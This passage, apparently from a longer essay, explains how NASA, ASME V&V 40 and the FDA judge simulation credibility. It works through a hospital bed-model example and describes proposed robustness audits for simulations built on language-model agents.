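NASA also has analysts score the model and its results on eleven factors, each from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4. A 4 for validation requires every output to match the real system at points that span all the conditions in which the system will operate. A 3 requires points that span a significant part of those conditions, and a 2 requires only that the points lie within them. The bed program might earn a 4 for ordinary winters. But if the hospital must also operate at up to 100 admissions a day, the five winters cover only a third of the range from 40 to 100, and the program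 probably earns a 2.

NASA's original scale had eight factors, of which use history came closest to a record of past successes. The 2024 edition has no separate factor for it and only recommends that analysts record how people have used the model in similar applications. NASA also advises against combining the scores into a total, which prevents a long record of routine use from making up for a missing test.

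NASA sets no minimum score. Each project chooses its own thresholds and reports any shortfall. According to the original text, quoted in *The NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* (Zang, 2010), the scale "does not purport to measure credibility" and only rates factors that affect a judgement about it.

### Question, context, risk and goals

Makers of medical devices face a similar problem, because they often cannot test a heart valve or other implant in the patients who will receive it. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a standard for them, V&V 40. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance in 2023 that follows much the same sequence.

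The user first writes down the question to be decided. For the hospital, the question is whether to build a 200-bed field hospital. The user then specifies the context of use, which is what the model will contribute to the answer. The bed program would estimate the highest number of occupied beds at 100 admissions a day, and that estimate would be the main evidence.

The user then judges the model risk, which depends on model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong decision could do. The program's influence is high if it is the planners' only evidence, and a wrong answer from it could leave 300 patients without a bed. NASA decides which models need to follow its standard in nearly the same way, and rates influence lower when there are plenty of data from the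 real system in its real environment. A novel scenario has no such data, so a simulation of it tends to get a high risk rating under both schemes.

The risk determines the credibility goals, which set how rigorous each kind of check must be. V&V 40 lists 13 factors, covering the code, the calculation, the comparison with data and the relevance of that comparison to the context of use. One factor is how far the tested conditions overlap with the intended ones. For a high-risk use, the planners might require tests to include full wards, and only the flood week comes close to meeting that goal.

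If the model misses a goal, its users can run more tests, improve the model, narrow its role or bring in other evidence so that less depends on it. For example, the planners could base their decision to build the field hospital partly on length-of-stay records from cities the virus has already reached, even if the bed program had never passed a test with full wards.

The FDA guidance lists a model's fit to the data used to tune it as a separate category from validation, so a manufacturer can't present that fit as validation. The guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms and excludes stand-alone machine learning models.

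### Listing every difference

V&V 40 leaves open how to decide whether a test is relevant enough. In 2017 Pras Pathmanathan, Richard Gray and colleagues proposed a method called applicability analysis. The user describes the context of use and the test evidence, lists every difference between them, and explains why each one does not undermine the prediction. Where the user has no good explanation, the evidence falls short. The method breaks the broad question of whether a test is relevant into narrow ones that specialists can answer.

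The table applies it to the bed program's use in a pandemic.

| Difference between the winters and the pandemic | Possible reason it doesn't matter | Does the reason hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 admissions a day instead of 40 to 60 | Patients still arrive, stay and leave | Yes, for the bookkeeping |
| Full wards instead of free beds | Crowding may not change how long patients stay | Unknown; the flood week is a partial test |
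| A new disease | Patients may still stay about six days | Unknown; cities already affected have records |
| Care homes may refuse patients | None | No; the planners must ask the homes |
| Transfers between hospitals may stop | Transfers may never have inflated the admission count | The planners can check now by counting patients instead of records |
| The planners need the worst day, but the 5 percent error is for ordinary days | Errors may be no larger on the busiest days | The planners can check now in the winter records |

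The largest numerical difference is in admissions, but it is the least worrying. A warning based only on the inputs would have flagged that row and missed the others. The planners' next step is to settle the last two rows, which they can do this week without new data.

The answers depend on the question. If the planners ask only whether the existing 400 beds will be enough, they can ignore anything that would lengthen the average stay, such as refusals by care homes, because it would only strengthen the conclusion that 400 beds are too few.

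Applicability analysis, like Steel's comparison of mechanisms, covers only what someone thinks to list. The stadium officials and researchers could have filled in such a table carefully before the May ceremony and still left out the families.

### Audits for simulations with language-model agents

Most of these methods assume that rewording the description of a person doesn't change how a simulation behaves. Ye found that it can when the simulation uses language-model agents. NASA (2025) added guidance on AI models to the handbook for its standard, and researchers have proposed audits specifically for simulated societies.

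Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 30 runs in each condition. Every agent received the same instruction to be strategic and maximise its own payoff. Only the format of the description changed, between plain prose, a bulleted list and a table. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the agents cooperated 98.2 percent of the time with prose and 23.0 percent with a bulleted list. The largest gap between formats was 77.7 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. These figures may not apply to the newer models released since.

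Interaction between the agents made the problem worse in three of the four models. Switching from prose to bullets moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points when it played against simple programs with fixed strategies, compared with 75 points when two copies played each other. A developer who tested the agents one at a time would have greatly underestimated the effect.

In a second experiment, 100 agents posted and replied on a simulated social network for 15 rounds. When their descriptions were rewritten from bullets to prose, GPT-5.2's agents took the same kind of action in 99.7 percent of cases, but chose the same person to reply to or repost in only 55.1 percent. With prose, they engaged more often with people who disagreed with them, and the network split less along lines of opinion. The change in formatting could have led a researcher studying polarisation to a different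 conclusion.

Ye and colleagues propose a five-step audit. Researchers state their claim and list the choices that could affect it. They separate choices that describe the real situation from those that should make no difference, such as the format of a description. They then decide in advance which choices to vary and what results would show that the claim still holds, run the variations, and limit the claim to the conditions in which it held. Ye and colleagues say the audit should be stricter for stronger claims, so it should be light when a simulation is used to suggest ideas, stricter when it is used to explain why something happens, and strictest when it is used to recommend a policy.

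At the stadium, the claim might be that the north-western exit clears the crowd faster than a gate behind the stage. The researchers would reword the agents' personalities, reorder the list of exits and substitute another language model, none of which should change the result. They would also vary the share of people who follow a volunteer's advice, which could change the result in reality. If the north-western exit is faster every time, the claim is robust. If it is faster only when most people follow the volunteers, the officials know the claim depends on that. If the faster exit changes with the wording, the simulation gives no reason to prefer either.

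Researchers can't vary every choice across several models, but Ye argues that they can concentrate on the choices most likely to affect their claim, as long as they report what they left out. The audits' results may also be unstable. In May 2026 Ye reported that, with GPT-5.2, showing agents more recommended posts increased polarisation, while changing how often they were active had no significant effect. In October Ye and colleagues reported the reverse for the same model, possibly because the set-up had changed.

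A robust simulation can still be wrong. The bed program would easily pass this kind of audit because it gives 600 however anyone words the request, yet it assumes that patients stay six days in full wards. Ye and colleagues agree that robustness is only one part of validity and that researchers still need to compare agents with people.

### Whether the rules improve decisions

There is little evidence that any of these rules leads to better decisions. None of the works described here compares decisions made with and without them. Schwarzburg and colleagues point out that NASA's standard contains an untested inference that good modelling practice will give decision-makers confidence. Their own proposed tool for scoring confidence is also untested in practice. A rule that works should make the hospital planners more confident about January and less confident about the pandemic, so more confidence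 is the wrong measure of success.

The closest experimental support for NASA's rule about warnings comes from *Warnings and Endorsements*, in which warning people about unusual cases improved their answers. However, the participants were correcting an AI's predictions, not making launch decisions. A direct test would give teams of engineers the same flawed simulation of a system whose behaviour the researchers know, have half the teams follow the rules, and count how many teams in each group reject the simulation's bad extrapolation.

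Critics object that the rules reward paperwork. When NASA consulted its ten centres in 2008, five did not agree with adopting the standard, and one of their main complaints was the burden of documentation. According to an older edition of NASA's software handbook, several of the original requirements could be met with a written record alone. A team that had done nothing could comply by recording that it had done nothing. Even under the 2024 edition of the standard, a project could score 0 on most of the eleven factors and still comply, as long as it reported the scores.

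NASA's engineering leadership replied that the burden is heavy only for teams whose modelling practices are immature. The contractor Lockheed Martin estimated that the standard would add 1 percent to the cost of its modelling projects. The company already held the top rating for disciplined development, so other organisations might pay more. Zang reports that NASA's centres were quite willing to impose the standard on contractors but very reluctant to follow it in their own work.

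The 2024 edition addresses part of the objection by requiring that someone actually verify and validate the model. Having to write things down can also change what engineers do. Zang notes that they are most reluctant to state that they have no estimate of uncertainty, although the standard allows it. That reluctance might lead them to produce a proper estimate, or a vague one just to fill the space.

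The stronger defence of written reasons is that other people can challenge them, even when the reasons are bad. The Columbia engineers, for example, argued from the low density of foam, but a reviewer who saw that argument beside a list of differences between the tests and the accident could have asked how much the piece of foam weighed.
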